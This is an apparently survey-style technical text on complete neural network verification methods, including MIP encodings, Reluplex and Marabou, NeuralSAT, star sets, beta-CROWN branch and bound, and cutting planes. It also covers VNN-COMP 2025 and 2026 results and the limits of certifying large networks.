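Checking every combination of cases for u unstable neurons would require solving up to 2ᵘ linear programs. Complete verifiers differ mainly in how they avoid solving most of these programs.

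### Encoding a ReLU with a binary variable

A mixed-integer programming solver minimises a linear function under linear constraints, with some variables restricted to whole numbers. To use one for verification, we need to describe each unstable ReLU in this form. Suppose that its weighted sum z lies between l < 0 and u > 0, and let h be its output. Add a variable s, with 1 for on and 0 for off. The encoding that Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2022), in *General Cutting Planes for Bound-Propagation-Based Neural Network Verification*, describe is then:

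- h ≥ 0
- h ≥ z
- h ≤ u·s
- h ≤ z − l(1 − s)
- s is 0 or 1

If s = 1, the fourth constraint becomes h ≤ z, which together with h ≥ z gives h = z. If s = 0, the third becomes h ≤ 0, so h = 0 and z cannot be positive. Stable neurons need no binary variable.

The solver starts by letting s take any value between 0 and 1. The third constraint then requires s ≥ h/u, and the fourth requires s ≤ (z − l − h)/(−l). Some s satisfies both exactly when h ≤ u(z − l)/(u − l), which is the top side of the triangle relaxation. At ε = 1, the relaxed solution for the two-input network was the input (1, 0) with h₁ = h₂ = 1.5. Both neurons then have s = 0.75, which is neither off (0) nor on (1). The solver picks one of them and solves the problem separately with its s set to 0 and to 1.

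The encoding is exact for any valid bounds l and u, but the search is faster when the bounds are tight. If we used −20 and 20 for the two-input network instead of −2 and 2, the relaxed problem would give a margin of −18.5 instead of −0.5. Verifiers therefore compute tight bounds for every neuron before they call the solver.

### Reluplex, Marabou and NeuralSAT

Satisfiability modulo theories (SMT) solvers decide whether a logical formula about numbers has a solution. Katz and colleagues found that giving such a solver every ReLU as a choice between two linear cases works only for very small networks, because the solver ends up going through the combinations of cases. Their verifier, Reluplex, postpones each choice for as long as possible.

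Reluplex extends the simplex method, the standard algorithm for linear programs, to search for a counterexample. For the two-input network at ε = 1, a counterexample must have x₁ and x₂ between −1 and 1 and h₁ + h₂ ≥ 2.5. Reluplex at first treats each z and its h as separate variables, so it might start from x = (0, 0) with h₁ = h₂ = 1.25. This satisfies every linear constraint, but h₁ and h₂ should both be 0 at that input. Reluplex repairs a wrong pair by changing h to max(0, z) or by changing z to match h. The repair may push other variables out of their bounds, and simplex steps bring them back.

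If no violations remain, Reluplex has found a counterexample. If the linear constraints have no solution even without the ReLU conditions, no counterexample exists. Reluplex splits on a ReLU only if the repairs don't settle the question, and it can backtrack later.

Marabou began as a reimplementation of Reluplex, but *Marabou 2.0* (Wu, Isac and colleagues, 2024) reports that a procedure called DeepSoI has replaced the original repairs as the default. DeepSoI adds up how badly an assignment violates the ReLUs and tries to reduce the total to zero. One way to measure each violation is h − max(0, z). For the two-input network at ε = 1, the total can't fall below 0.5, because a counterexample needs h₁ + h₂ ≥ 2.5 and the true ReLU outputs sum to at most 2. However, the minimisation is a randomised local search, so failing to reach zero doesn't rule out a counterexample, and Marabou has to split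 on a ReLU. It chooses the one with the largest estimated effect on the total.

Marabou also recomputes linear bounds with DeepPoly/CROWN at every new search state, which may show that more neurons are stable. It now represents every split as a tighter bound on an existing variable instead of a new equation, which cut the running time of its simplex engine by more than half.

NeuralSAT takes more from SAT solvers. It follows DPLL(T), the usual design of SMT solvers, in which one component chooses true-or-false values and another checks whether the choices are consistent with the arithmetic. NeuralSAT chooses the states of neurons and uses bounds on the network for the arithmetic check. Duong, Nguyen and Dwyer (2023) explain in *A DPLL(T) Framework for Verifying Deep Neural Networks* that it differs from earlier verifiers in combining such bounds with learning from failed choices.

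Suppose that NeuralSAT has set neuron 3 off, neuron 7 on and neuron 12 on, and the bounds rule out a counterexample. If the state of neuron 3 was irrelevant, the solver can record the clause "7 is off or 12 is off". Whenever it later sets neuron 7 on, it sets neuron 12 off without computing bounds for the other case. It can also restart with a different order of choices and keep the clauses it has learned. Learning clauses helps most when the same few neurons cause contradictions in many parts of the search.

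### Exact reachability with star sets

The methods so far search for a single counterexample. Reachability analysis instead computes the full set of outputs that the input region can produce, then checks whether any of them has the wrong class.

A star set consists of all points c + α₁v₁ + … + αₖvₖ whose coefficients αᵢ satisfy a given list of linear inequalities. *Algorithms for Verifying Deep Neural Networks* (2019) describes the two operations a verifier needs. Applying a layer's weighted sums changes only c and the vectors vᵢ, and fixing a neuron's state only adds an inequality. Both operations take little computation, so star sets are much faster than general polyhedra, as *NNV* (2020), a paper on a verification tool of that name, reports.

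For the two-input network at ε = 1, start with x₁ = α₁ and x₂ = α₂, both between −1 and 1. The weighted sums are α₁ + α₂ and α₁ − α₂. For each neuron, the verifier splits every star in two. In the "off" half it sets the neuron's output to zero, and in the "on" half it leaves the output unchanged. This gives four stars:

| Neuron 1 | Neuron 2 | y₂ | Largest y₂ |
|---|---|---|---|
| on | on | 2α₁ | 2 |
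| on | off | α₁ + α₂ | 2 |
| off | on | α₁ − α₂ | 2 |
| off | off | 0 | 0 |

So y₂ never exceeds 2, and the smallest margin is 0.5. At ε = 1.5 the same stars would give all the counterexamples, because the αᵢ are still the original inputs. In the first star, for example, the counterexamples are the inputs with x₁ > 1.25 and both weighted sums non-negative. Having the full set of counterexamples helps diagnose a faulty network, and the other methods don't provide it.

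On the collision-avoidance networks that Katz and colleagues verified, exact star sets were on average almost 19 times faster than Reluplex, according to *A Review of Formal Methods applied to Machine Learning* (2021). But the method splits on every unstable neuron, whether or not that neuron matters to the query, and each split can double the number of stars. *Towards Verified and Targeted Explanations through Formal Methods* (2026) describes the exact version as often infeasible for very large networks or inputs with many dimensions. Tools that use stars therefore also have an approximate version, which keeps one star per layer and relaxes the unstable neurons.

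### Branch and bound

Branch and bound splits only where the bounds fail to prove the query. It repeats four steps:

1. Compute a lower bound on the margin over the current region.
2. If the bound is positive, discard the region, since it contains no counterexample.
3. Otherwise, choose an unstable neuron or an input coordinate and split the region in two.
4. Add the split to each half as a constraint, and return to step 1.

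The query holds once no regions remain. If the verifier finds a real counterexample on the way, the query fails.

The two-input network at ε = 1 needs two splits. The bounds in this table come from the backward linear method, with l = −2 and u = 2 for each unstable neuron:

| Region | Lower bound on the margin | Minimum |
|---|---|---|
| everything | 0.5 − x₁ | −0.5 |
| neuron 1 off | 1.5 − (x₁ − x₂)/2 | 0.5 |
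| neuron 1 on | 1.5 − 1.5x₁ − 0.5x₂ | −0.5 |
| neuron 1 on, neuron 2 on | 2.5 − 2x₁ | 0.5 |
| neuron 1 on, neuron 2 off | 2.5 − x₁ − x₂ | 0.5 |

With neuron 1 off, h₁ is 0 and only h₂ needs a relaxation, so the verifier proves this half without another split. With neuron 1 on, the bound is still −0.5. This value occurs at (1, 1), where the relaxation allows h₂ to be 1 although its true value is 0. Splitting on neuron 2 removes this error. The search ends with three leaves, the regions that need no further splitting, and each has a smallest margin of exactly 0.5.

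Splitting on inputs also works. If we cut the box at x₁ = 0 and recompute l and u in each half, the bound is about 1.17 on the left but still about −0.17 on the right. Cutting the right half again at x₁ = 0.5 gives bounds of 0.7 and 0.1, so three boxes are enough. If we had first cut at x₂ = 0, both halves would have had a bound of −0.17, and neither would have been verified.

The choice of split can greatly affect the running time, but not the correctness of the answer. BaBSR, a common rule for choosing which neuron to split, estimates how much each split would raise the bound and picks the one with the largest estimate. A later rule, filtered smart branching, uses BaBSR to shortlist a few neurons, then chooses among them by computing the actual bounds for each. In *Beta-CROWN*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2021) compared the two rules on one CIFAR-10 network and found that filtered smart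 branching reduced the average number of branches from about 510,000 to 208,000.

### Split constraints and β-CROWN

Ordinary bound propagation minimises over the whole input box, even when a split has ruled out part of it. This did no harm in the example above, but it often makes the bound worse. Suppose that in a branch where x₁ + x₂ ≤ 0, the linear bound on the margin is 1 − x₁ − 0.5x₂. Its minimum over the box is −0.5, at (1, 1), but that point is outside the branch.

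A linear program would take the constraint into account, but solving one in every branch is slow. In β-CROWN, Wang and colleagues instead add the constraint to the bound, with a multiplier β ≥ 0:

1 − x₁ − 0.5x₂ + β(x₁ + x₂).

Within the branch the extra term is never positive, so adding it still gives a valid lower bound. The minimum of this bound over the box is 1 − |β − 1| − |β − 0.5|. At β = 0 this minimum is −0.5 again, but any β between 0.5 and 1 gives 0.5, which is the true minimum of the linear bound within the branch.

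For a neuron in a deeper layer, β-CROWN adds the term when the backward calculation reaches that layer, then carries it back to the inputs with the rest of the bound. Gradient ascent improves the multipliers and the slopes of the relaxation together. Wang and colleagues proved that with the best multipliers and slopes, and with l and u fixed, β-CROWN gives the same bound as the linear program. Unlike a linear programming solver, it runs efficiently on graphics processors, which can handle many branches at once.

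The multipliers also reveal branches that contain no inputs. Suppose that one neuron's weighted sum is x₁ + x₂ − 1 and another's is −x₁ − x₂ − 1. They can't both be on, since x₁ + x₂ would have to be at least 1 and at most −1. With the same β for both constraints, the added terms are

−β(x₁ + x₂ − 1) − β(−x₁ − x₂ − 1) = 2β,

so the bound grows without limit as β increases. Without multipliers, the bound for this empty branch could stay negative even after every neuron had been split. The verifier would then be unable to finish without calling a linear programming solver.

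### Why the search ends, and why it can take too long

Each neuron split makes at least one of the u unstable neurons linear, so no path through the search tree has more than u splits, and the tree has at most 2ᵘ leaves. At a leaf where every neuron is fixed, the best multipliers give the exact minimum, which either proves the property for that leaf or yields a counterexample. Wang and colleagues use this argument to prove that β-CROWN with neuron splitting is complete.

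The argument does not apply to input splitting, because a box can be halved indefinitely. The bounds become more accurate as the boxes shrink, so the search ends if the smallest margin is positive. If that margin is exactly zero, the search may never end, because some bounds, such as the interval bounds on x₁ + ReLU(x₂ − x₁), never become exact.

The search tree grows exponentially when several relaxation errors must all be removed in every branch. An example is a network made of k copies of the two-input network, each with its own pair of inputs, where the second score is the sum of the copies' second scores and the first score is fixed at 2k + 0.5. At ε = 1 the true minimum margin is 0.5, but the relaxation overestimates each copy's score by 1, so the initial bound is 0.5 − k. A leaf has a positive bound only after the search has split all k copies into cases. Each copy requires three cases,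 so the tree has 3ᵏ leaves, which is 59,049 for ten copies and about 3.5 billion for twenty.

A person would deal with each copy separately, which takes only 3k cases. Standard branch and bound cannot do this because its branches share no information, so it has to prove the same fact about the second copy again for every case of the first.

An unfinished search still gives a valid bound for the whole query, namely the lowest bound among the remaining regions, and this bound usually improves as the search continues. On a small convolutional MNIST network, Wang and colleagues certified 72.7% of images in an average of 7 seconds each. PRIMA, one of the best methods based on relaxing several neurons together, certified 59.8% in 42 seconds, and attacks showed that no method could exceed 73.2%. For this network, splitting with quickly computed bounds worked better than a tighter relaxation without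 splitting.

### Cutting planes

A cutting plane, or cut, is an extra linear constraint that tightens the relaxation without excluding any values the network's neurons can take. For the k copies above, the cut h₁ + h₂ ≤ 2 is valid for each pair. With these k cuts, the initial bound is 0.5 and the verifier doesn't need to split.

Mixed-integer solvers are good at finding cuts, including cuts that connect neurons in distant layers, but slow at computing bounds. Zhang and colleagues' GCP-CROWN therefore runs a commercial solver with branching turned off, just to generate cuts. Meanwhile, branch and bound runs on a graphics processor and adds each cut as it arrives, giving it a multiplier like the one for a split.

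They tested it on a set of CIFAR-10 queries called oval20. The table gives averages over the 100 queries for one of its three networks, and counts a timeout as 3,600 seconds:

| Method | Bounds in each branch | Branches | Seconds | Timeouts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BaBSR | linear programs | 1,021 | 2,368 | 36% |
| mixed-integer solver with tight l and u | linear programs and cuts | 8,523 | 336 | 3% |
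| β-CROWN | bound propagation | 208,018 | 118 | 3% |
| GCP-CROWN | bound propagation and cuts | 2,581 | 4 | 0% |

β-CROWN got through about 1,800 branches a second, compared with less than one for BaBSR, which more than made up for needing more of them. Cuts then reduced the number of branches by almost 99%. The reduction in time from 118 to 4 seconds is less general than it looks, because three timeouts account for 108 of the 118 seconds. On the other 97 queries β-CROWN averaged about 10 seconds. The main benefit of the cuts was that they made those three hard queries solvable.

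On large networks the mixed-integer solver may not return any cuts before time runs out. BICCOS, the method that Zhou, Brix and colleagues (2025), in *Scalable Neural Network Verification with Branch-and-bound Inferred Cutting Planes*, introduced, gets its cuts from the search itself. If a branch with neurons 1 and 3 both off contains no counterexample, then in any counterexample at least one of them is on. In terms of the binary variables this is

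s₁ + s₃ ≥ 1.

This is the same inference as NeuralSAT's learned clauses, in a form that bound propagation can use. (Unlike an ordinary cut, it may exclude real behaviour of the network, but only behaviour that the verifier has already proved safe.)

By itself, such a cut is useless in the tree that produced it, because every other branch already has neuron 1 or neuron 3 on and so satisfies the constraint. BICCOS therefore tries to shorten the list of neurons by dropping those that contributed least to the bound and checking whether the proof still works. If the proof works with only neuron 3 fixed off, the cut becomes s₃ = 1, which helps in branches where neuron 1 is on. BICCOS also grows several shallow trees at the start, each with different splits, since a cut from one tree is valid in all the others.

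The gains on large networks were moderate. On a CIFAR-100 benchmark from 2024, BICCOS verified 125 queries, while β-CROWN and GCP-CROWN each verified 119. At most 168 could be verified, because attacks had found counterexamples to the rest. On a similar TinyImageNet benchmark, BICCOS verified 140 queries, β-CROWN 135 and GCP-CROWN 134, out of at most 157. These networks come from families with 14 to 32 million parameters.

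### Clipping the input region

Each new branch adds constraints that could also tighten the bounds l and u for neurons inside the network. Most verifiers keep the initial bounds because recalculating them in every branch takes too long. *Clip-and-Verify* (Zhou, Chavez and colleagues, 2025) introduces ways to update them with less computation.

Their first method, relaxed clipping, shrinks the input box. For the two-input network at ε = 1, the initial bound on the margin is 0.5 − x₁. This is already positive wherever x₁ < 0.5, so any counterexample must have x₁ between 0.5 and 1. On this smaller box, both weighted sums lie between −0.5 and 2 instead of −2 and 2. The upper line for each neuron becomes 0.8z + 0.4, so

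margin ≥ 2.5 − 1.6x₁ − 0.8 ≥ 0.1.

The query now holds without any splits. (The published method clips after splitting, but the calculation is the same.)

The verifier can evaluate its stored linear bounds over the smaller box instead of propagating bounds through the network again. On one network with three hidden layers, this took 0.3 seconds per subproblem instead of 10. A constraint from a neuron split can also shrink the box.

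Relaxed clipping becomes less effective as the number of inputs grows. With two copies of the two-input network, the initial bound is 0.5 minus the sum of the two x₁ values, so clipping only restricts each x₁ to at least −0.5. With three or more copies, the box doesn't shrink at all, because the other copies' x₁ values can be large enough to allow any value of the remaining one.

The second method, complete clipping, uses the constraints directly to tighten l and u for selected neurons, instead of first replacing the remaining region with a box. With one constraint, this reduces to finding the best value of a single multiplier, which can be done exactly by sorting the points where the slope changes. With several constraints, the method adjusts one multiplier at a time. In the reported tests, a round took 0.0028 seconds, while a commercial linear programming solver limited to ten iterations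 took 2.47 seconds for similar accuracy.

The table compares both methods against the same verifier without clipping, on three benchmarks with few inputs. It gives the number of subproblems, in millions, and the total time for the queries that each version verified.

| Benchmark | No clipping | Relaxed clipping | Complete clipping |
|---|---|---|---|
| aircraft collision avoidance | 7.2m, 281 s | 2.6m, 150 s | 1.5m, 169 s |
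| stability of neural controllers | 142.3m, 115 s | 66.4m, 98 s | 5.3m, 84 s |
| networks in computer systems | 4.4m, 1,581 s | 2.3m, 1,166 s | 2.1m, 2,846 s |

Fewer subproblems do not always mean less time. Complete clipping removed 96% of the subproblems on the controller benchmark but reduced the running time by only 27%. On the last benchmark, it removed about half of the subproblems, but verification took 80% longer because clipping took more time than solving the removed subproblems would have.

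Complete clipping helped more on harder problems. For one controller of a simulated quadrotor, the verifier timed out after three days without clipping. It finished in 58 hours with relaxed clipping and in 22 hours with complete clipping. On a version with a larger region, it finished only with complete clipping, after 29 hours.

It also helps with neuron splitting on image networks. On the CIFAR-100 benchmark, adding it to BICCOS raised the number of verified queries from 121 to 131. The BICCOS paper reports 125 rather than 121 for BICCOS alone, so differences of a few queries between publications may come from the hardware or settings.

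### Which method suits which query

The number of inputs largely determines whether to split on inputs or neurons. The collision-avoidance networks have only five inputs, so a few cuts in the input box can stabilise many neurons at once. A CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 input values, each with little effect on any neuron, so halving the range of one achieves almost nothing. When Marabou divides a query between processors, by default it splits on inputs only if the network has at most ten inputs.

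For small fully connected networks, a mixed-integer solver with tight bounds is often enough. Zhang and colleagues left three such benchmarks out of their main comparison because these solvers could handle them directly. On larger networks, the solver certifies fewer images than branch and bound with fast bound propagation. For one convolutional CIFAR-10 network, it certified 27%, compared with 46.5% for β-CROWN and 48.5% for GCP-CROWN. Branch and bound with fast bound propagation is therefore the usual choice for image classifiers, with cuts added for the queries it can't finish.

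It is harder to say when SMT solvers are best. Wu and colleagues included a mixed-integer mode in Marabou because SMT and mixed-integer solving tend to succeed on different queries, and neither is always faster. SMT solvers also accept more general queries, since users can add linear constraints on any of the variables. Exact star sets are worth the computation mainly for small networks where the user wants the whole set of counterexamples.

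Many tools now combine several of these methods. *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025) reproduces the developers' descriptions of their tools. α,β-CROWN includes β-CROWN, both kinds of cuts, and clipping, and it switches to a mixed-integer solver for smaller networks. PyRAT splits on inputs for small problems and on neurons for larger ReLU networks, while CORA splits on both at the same time. NNV first tests sample inputs for a counterexample, then tries increasingly precise approximations, and computes exact star sets only if these fail.

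## What current verification tools can certify

The best verifiers of 2026 can decide almost every query on small networks with few inputs, and most of the hard queries on image classifiers with a few million parameters. They still perform poorly on attention layers, the main component of language models, even in tiny networks.

Most of the evidence comes from VNN-COMP, an annual competition held since 2020. Its seventh edition ended in Lisbon in July 2026, with 13 ranked tools and 3,373 queries in the main track. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen et al., 2026) reports that α,β-CROWN came first, as it had in 2025, solving 3,164 of the queries (94%). Vibecheck, a newcomer, came second with 3,108. Doug Wehbe and Stanley Bak built it in two months with Claude Code, Anthropic's AI programming tool, by combining known methods such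 as bound propagation, star sets and branch and bound.

### How to pose a query

A query consists of a network, a specification and a time limit. The network is an ONNX file, a standard format that lists a network's operations and weights. The specification is a text file in a format called VNN-LIB, and it describes the counterexample rather than the property that should hold. For the two-input network at ε = 1, it asks for an input and the resulting scores such that:

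- x₁ is at least −1 and at most 1
- x₂ is at least −1 and at most 1
- y₂ is at least y₁

A verifier returns "unsat" if no counterexample exists, which means that the network is robust. The network is robust at ε = 1, so "unsat" is the correct answer there. If we widen both input ranges to ±1.5, the correct answer is "sat", and the tool must also supply a counterexample such as (1.5, 0). The competition's organisers then run the network on that input.

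A tie also satisfies the last condition, so at ε = 1.25, where the two scores tie, the answer is "sat", although the query holds under the smallest-index rule. With ten classes, the last condition becomes nine alternatives joined by "or", one for each rival class.

The first version of VNN-LIB could not compare a network's output with its input, so the designers of one benchmark added connections that copy the inputs to the output layer. It also did not allow nonlinear conditions, so another group that wanted to check predictions about a power grid against equations with sines and cosines had to build those equations into the network. Version 2.0, which Matthew Daggitt announced on the mailing list *vnn-list* in December 2025, allows nonlinear conditions and several networks in one query, so users can ask directly whether two networks are equivalent. Every benchmark in the 2026 main track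 had a version in the new format, although tools went back to the old format when they could not read something in the new one.

### Rules and rankings

The 2025 and 2026 competitions used the same scoring. A correct answer, whether "holds" or "violated", earns 10 points, and a wrong one loses 150. Timeouts and "unknown" earn nothing, and there is no bonus for speed. When tools disagree, the one that answered "violated" must provide a valid counterexample.

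Each team chooses one of three Amazon cloud machines that cost the same to rent. Two have a graphics processor, and the third has 64 virtual processor cores instead. Whoever proposes a benchmark sets its time limits, which may total at most six hours.

The best tool on each benchmark gets a score of 100 and the others get a proportional share, with zero for a negative total. The final score is the sum over all benchmarks. The main track, called the regular track, contains the benchmarks that at least half of the participants voted for, and the rest form an extended track. This table gives the regular-track results for both years:

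| Tool | 2026 place | 2026 score (maximum 2,400) | 2026 queries solved | 2025 place | 2025 score (maximum 1,600) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| α,β-CROWN | 1 | 2,344.0 | 94% | 1 | 1,566.9 |
| Vibecheck | 2 | 2,278.6 | 92% | – | – |
| PyRAT | 3 | 1,813.6 | 79% | 3 | 1,228.4 |
| NeuralSAT | 4 | 1,725.5 | 78% | 2 | 1,430.2 |
| NNV | 5 | 1,149.5 | 59% | 5 | 796.4 |
| CORA | 6 | 1,055.5 | 53% | 4 | 987.2 |
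| Bright | 7 | 1,000.5 | 61% | – | – |
| n2v | 8 | 984.5 | 50% | – | – |
| SuperSimple | 9 | 665.3 | 46% | – | – |
| ACT | 10 | 650.3 | 46% | – | – |
| nnenum | 11 | 489.3 | 41% | 6 | 740.3 |
| SobolBox | 12 | 450.8 | 17% | 7 | 593.3 |
| Agate | 13 | 0 | 8% | – | – |

The 2025 competition had 16 regular and 9 extended benchmarks. Eight teams entered, but one withdrew during the evaluation. In their report on that year, Kaulen and colleagues also rank the tools under a rule that allows counterexamples a numerical error of up to one millionth. NNV and nnenum swap places in that ranking. In 2026 there were 24 regular and 6 extended benchmarks, and α,β-CROWN won the extended track with the full 600 points.

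Wrong answers changed the 2026 ranking. NeuralSAT solved 89% of the queries in a benchmark of sentence classifiers, but 86 penalties reduced its score on that benchmark to zero. Without them, it would have finished third, about one point ahead of PyRAT. Agate scored zero mostly because a late bug in the code that writes out counterexamples led to hundreds of penalties.

### Results on particular networks

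The next table shows the share of queries that the four leading tools solved on six benchmarks in 2026. ACAS Xu is the set of collision-avoidance networks that Katz and colleagues first verified, VGG16 is an image classifier for ImageNet, and the networks in the last row come from certified training.

| Benchmark | Parameters | Input region | Time limit per query | Queries | α,β-CROWN | Vibecheck | PyRAT | NeuralSAT |
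|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ACAS Xu | 13,000 | ranges for 5 inputs | 116 s | 186 | 100% | 100% | 100% | 98.4% |
| CIFAR-100 | 2.5–3.8 million | ε not stated | 100 s | 200 | 80.0% | 79.0% | 59.5% | 68.5% |
| TinyImageNet | 3.6 million | ε not stated | 100 s | 200 | 88.5% | 89.0% | 55.0% | 68.0% |
| Vision transformers | 68,000–76,000 | ε = 1/255 | 100 s | 200 | 61.5% | 55.5% | 35.0% | 31.5% |
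| VGG16 | 138 million | from 1 pixel to the whole image | 20 min on average | 18 | 100% | 88.9% | 83.3% | 83.3% |
| Certified training | not stated | ε = 1/255, 2/255 or 8/255 | 6 min on average | 60 | 63.3% | 55.0% | 26.7% | 33.3% |

The ACAS Xu queries originally took from seconds to days to verify, and some never finished. Three tools can now solve each of the 186 queries within two minutes.

On the CIFAR-100 benchmark, α,β-CROWN proved robustness for 127 images, found counterexamples for 33 and left 40 undecided. On TinyImageNet, it proved robustness for 139 images and found counterexamples for 38. For VGG16 and the vision transformers, the four tools proved robustness in every query they solved.

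ACT reported that all 200 vision-transformer queries hold, while the next best tool proved 123 (61.5%). ACT's result may be a real advance, but a program that always answered "holds" could have got the same result, because the benchmark's designers removed every image on which a strong attack succeeded. They warn that the remaining queries may not expose an unsound verifier. ACT also solved only 24.5% of the CIFAR-100 queries and gave ten incorrect answers on other benchmarks, so 61.5% seems the safer estimate of what tools can do with these transformers.

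### What the percentages leave out

The share of queries solved on a benchmark does not measure certified accuracy, because the queries are rarely a random sample. For CIFAR-100, the designers dropped every image that CROWN could verify without splitting. They kept a proportion of images with known adversarial examples, about 18%, to catch unsound tools. Tools would solve more than 80% of an unfiltered sample, because the removed queries were easy.

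SuperSimple, a minimal tool that Konstantin Kaulen entered as a baseline, helps show which benchmarks are easy. It runs an attack and then computes CROWN-style bounds, without splitting the problem into subproblems. It solved 99% of the queries on a set of malware classifiers, so that benchmark no longer separates good verifiers from simple ones. On CIFAR-100, it found as many counterexamples as α,β-CROWN but proved nothing.

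The benchmark from certified training shows how much the selection of queries affects the share a tool solves. Kaulen first ran α,β-CROWN on all 10,000 test images for each of six networks, with a limit of 1,000 seconds per image. Only 5% of the 60,000 queries timed out. He then picked 60 queries across the range of difficulty, including 18 that had timed out, and the same tool solved 63% of these in the competition.

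His full runs also give ranges for two of the networks trained on CIFAR-10 at ε = 2/255:

| Network | Accuracy on unmodified images | Certified accuracy | Timeouts | Possible robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| standard width | 83.54% | 66.04% | 6.58% | 66.04–72.62% |
| wide | 85.37% | 60.28% | 14.33% | 60.28–74.61% |

The standard network's 66.04% is slightly above the 65.20% that AD-CERT reached. The wide network has a lower certified accuracy, but this doesn't prove that it is less robust, because the two ranges overlap. Determining which network is more robust would require a faster verifier or more time.

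A query counts as "solved" when a tool finds either a proof or a counterexample, and in some benchmarks most of the solved queries are counterexamples. On a set of fully connected image classifiers with a 30-second limit, α,β-CROWN solved 84% of the queries, with 127 counterexamples and only 25 proofs. On a set of traffic-sign classifiers, α,β-CROWN solved 80% of the queries, all with counterexamples, and no tool produced a proof. Across the regular track, α,β-CROWN produced 1,982 proofs and 1,182 counterexamples.

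Some tools can return "holds" without proving that the property holds. SobolBox estimates a network's range of outputs by sampling and optimisation, and its developer describes the resulting "holds" answers as unsound. It still scored 100 on two benchmarks because its answers happened to be correct. NNV includes a method for large networks that gives only probabilistic guarantees.

Normalising scores by benchmark has odd effects. The sentence-classifier benchmark has 1,080 queries and VGG16 has 18, so one VGG16 query counts as much as 60 sentence queries. One tool's result can also lower the other tools' scores. α,β-CROWN finished 56 points short of the maximum, and ACT's answers on the vision transformers accounted for 38.5 of those points.

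Developers see the benchmarks in advance and tune their tools to them, so a new user with default settings may do worse, though NeuralSAT's developers say that it needs no tuning. Developers also propose many of the benchmarks. The α,β-CROWN team proposed or helped to propose 7 of the 24 in the regular track, which could favour its tool, although Vibecheck did almost as well on most of those 7.

### Do the tools solve the same queries?

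A weaker tool can solve queries that the winner cannot, and a ranking may not show this. König (2025), in *Automated machine learning for neural network verification*, tested for this by running eight complete verifiers on default settings. The test used 79 MNIST and CIFAR-10 networks from the literature, with 100 robustness queries for each at ε = 0.012. The experiments, which also covered other radii, took about one year of GPU time and 16 years of CPU time.

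The table gives his results for networks with ReLUs and no pooling layers, with 2,500 queries in each row:

| Verifiers | Dataset | Solved by at least one | Solved by all |
|---|---|---|---|
| five on CPUs | MNIST | 1,913 | 42 |
| five on CPUs | CIFAR-10 | 972 | 0 |
| three on GPUs | MNIST | 2,308 | 948 |
| three on GPUs | CIFAR-10 | 2,364 | 1,048 |

König also measured how much each verifier adds to the others, and concluded that the best ones complement each other strongly. The gaps alone do not prove this, because one poor tool is enough to make the last column small. He found the same in the 2022 competition results. The verifiers nnenum and PeregriNN both did well on fully connected networks, but each solved many queries that the other did not.

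The 2026 results suggest a smaller benefit from combining tools. Apart from ACT on the vision transformers, no tool beat α,β-CROWN by more than one query on any regular benchmark. This may be because α,β-CROWN now includes several methods that used to be in separate tools, and because its developers tune it for each benchmark. Tools with equal totals can still solve different queries, so a second verifier is worth trying on any query the first leaves undecided.

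König also questions comparisons between CPU and GPU tools. A CPU verifier can run a separate query on each core, whereas a GPU verifier usually needs the whole GPU for one query. Someone with thousands of queries might therefore do better with a CPU tool than they would expect from the competition results. The top eight tools in the 2026 competition all ran on a machine with a GPU.

### What makes a network hard to verify

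The number of parameters in a network is a poor guide to how difficult it is to verify. α,β-CROWN solved every query on VGG16, which has 138 million parameters, but fewer than two-thirds of the queries on transformers with at most 76,000. Another benchmark concerns the stability of a simulated quadrotor's controller and uses a network with only 275 parameters. α,β-CROWN and Vibecheck solved all 80 of its queries, but PyRAT solved only 8.

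Unstable neurons matter more. One of the 2026 benchmarks, Relusplitter, takes existing networks and turns stable neurons into unstable ones without changing what the network computes. To see how this is possible, take a neuron that is always on, with a weighted sum z between 1 and 3. Its output is z, which we can also write as

2 + ReLU(z − 2) − ReLU(2 − z).

Both new neurons can be on or off. When z = 2, both are zero, but the triangle relaxation allows each to be as large as 0.5, which permits outputs from 1.5 to 2.5. A verifier now has to split on neurons that previously caused no difficulty. α,β-CROWN and Vibecheck still solved all 120 queries in this benchmark, which includes some of the original networks, while PyRAT solved 78% and Bright 68%.

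Training can have the opposite effect. The CIFAR-100 networks are feasible to verify partly because their designers used CROWN bounds during training.

Input regions in which many values vary are hard to verify for two reasons. Splitting on inputs achieves little when thousands of them vary, as explained earlier. The bounds also need a lot of memory, because a linear bound has one coefficient for each varying input. VGG16 takes 150,528 input values, and its last convolutional layers have 100,352 neurons each. A full set of bounds for one such layer would need about 15 billion coefficients, or 60 gigabytes, while the largest GPU in the competition has 24 gigabytes. A verifier can process the neurons in batches, but this takes longer. If only ten pixels vary, each bound has 30 coefficients. The VGG16 benchmark includes such small regions, so its 100% result is less impressive than the size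 of the network suggests.

Some benchmarks reduce the number of inputs by putting an image generator in front of the classifier. In one, a few variables control how the generator shears a handwritten digit, so the region is a set of sheared digits instead of a box of pixel values. Six tools solved all 72 queries in this benchmark. This approach partly addresses the objection that an ℓ∞ box leaves out changes such as shifts, but the guarantee covers only images the generator can produce.

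The certified region may also be too small to matter in practice. For classifiers on an indoor robot, the leading tools solved 99% of queries about camera movement, but those queries covered only movements on the order of a hundredth of a millimetre, or 0.00025 degrees.

Attention layers are hard to verify because they multiply pairs of values that both depend on the input, and then apply the softmax function, which involves exponentials and a division. For example, if two such values both lie between −1 and 1, the tightest convex relaxation of their product over that range allows anything from −1 to 1 when both values are zero, although the true product is zero. Splitting the range reduces this error but doesn't eliminate it, so the verifier may have to keep splitting, whereas a ReLU becomes exactly linear once it is split into "on" and "off".

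### Compared with the models in use

The transformers in the competition are much simpler than ordinary ones. They have two or three layers with three attention heads each. Their designers also replaced the usual layer normalisation, which divides by a quantity that depends on the input, with a version that is linear once training ends. ViT-Base, a standard vision transformer, has 12 layers and 86 million parameters, over a thousand times as many parameters as the competition models.

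The gap is larger for language models. The biggest ones with published weights have around a trillion parameters, about seven thousand times as many as VGG16, and no benchmark in the competition is close to that size. The sentence classifiers use a language model to turn each sentence into a list of numbers, but the verifier only checks the small network that classifies those numbers. That network has about 4,000 parameters, and the certificate does not cover the language model.

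LipNeXt's image classifiers are far larger than any network in the competition, but their certificates depend on a special design, so this approach cannot certify existing networks that lack it.

Many networks in engineering are small enough for current tools. Collins Aerospace contributed three networks that estimate how long an aircraft component will last, with between 60,000 and 262,000 parameters. Seven tools solved all 62 queries about them, including queries about whether the estimate stays stable when sensor readings change by up to 40%.

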